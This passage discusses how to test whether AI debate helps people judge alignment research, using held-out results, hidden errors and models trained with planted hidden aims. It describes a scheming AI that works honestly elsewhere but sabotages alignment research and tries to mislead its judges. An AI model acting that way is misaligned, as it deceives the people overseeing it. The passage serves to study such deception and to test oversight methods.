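Suppose a company finds that people judge business plans better after hearing two AI systems debate them. To learn whether the same method helps with alignment, researchers would need similar questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge but other people can't, or research projects completed too recently for the model to have learned the results.

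Carlsmith describes a test of this kind in string theory. Developers would keep recent results out of a model's training data, and physicists from other specialities would then try to reproduce them with the model's help. Researchers could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether the method helps people who missed the mistakes find them. Philosophy is closer than string theory to the parts of alignment research that no experiment can settle.

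The most convincing evidence would come from a method that its developers had stopped adjusting before they tried it on alignment research. People using it should be able to:

- find errors that a separate team has hidden in a collection of alignment papers
- give calibrated probabilities when several papers share an assumption that nobody has pointed out to them
- do both of these when the AI systems that wrote the papers are much more capable than the people judging them
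- do so even when those systems are trying to mislead them.

The last condition is especially important because, as Carlsmith points out, a scheming system might do honest work in other fields and sabotage only alignment research. Success at judging its biology or business plans would then be a poor guide to how well people can judge its alignment research.

Researchers could also train models to have hidden aims and count how many the method detects. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 percent, they would have to test 299 such models without a miss. Showing a miss rate below one in a thousand with 99 percent confidence would take 4,603, the number Bloomfield and Littlewood give for tests of a safety system's software. Their figure assumes that the tests are representative of real use. Aims that researchers plant may be easier to find than aims that a model develops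 by itself, and testing more models with planted aims would not show whether they are.
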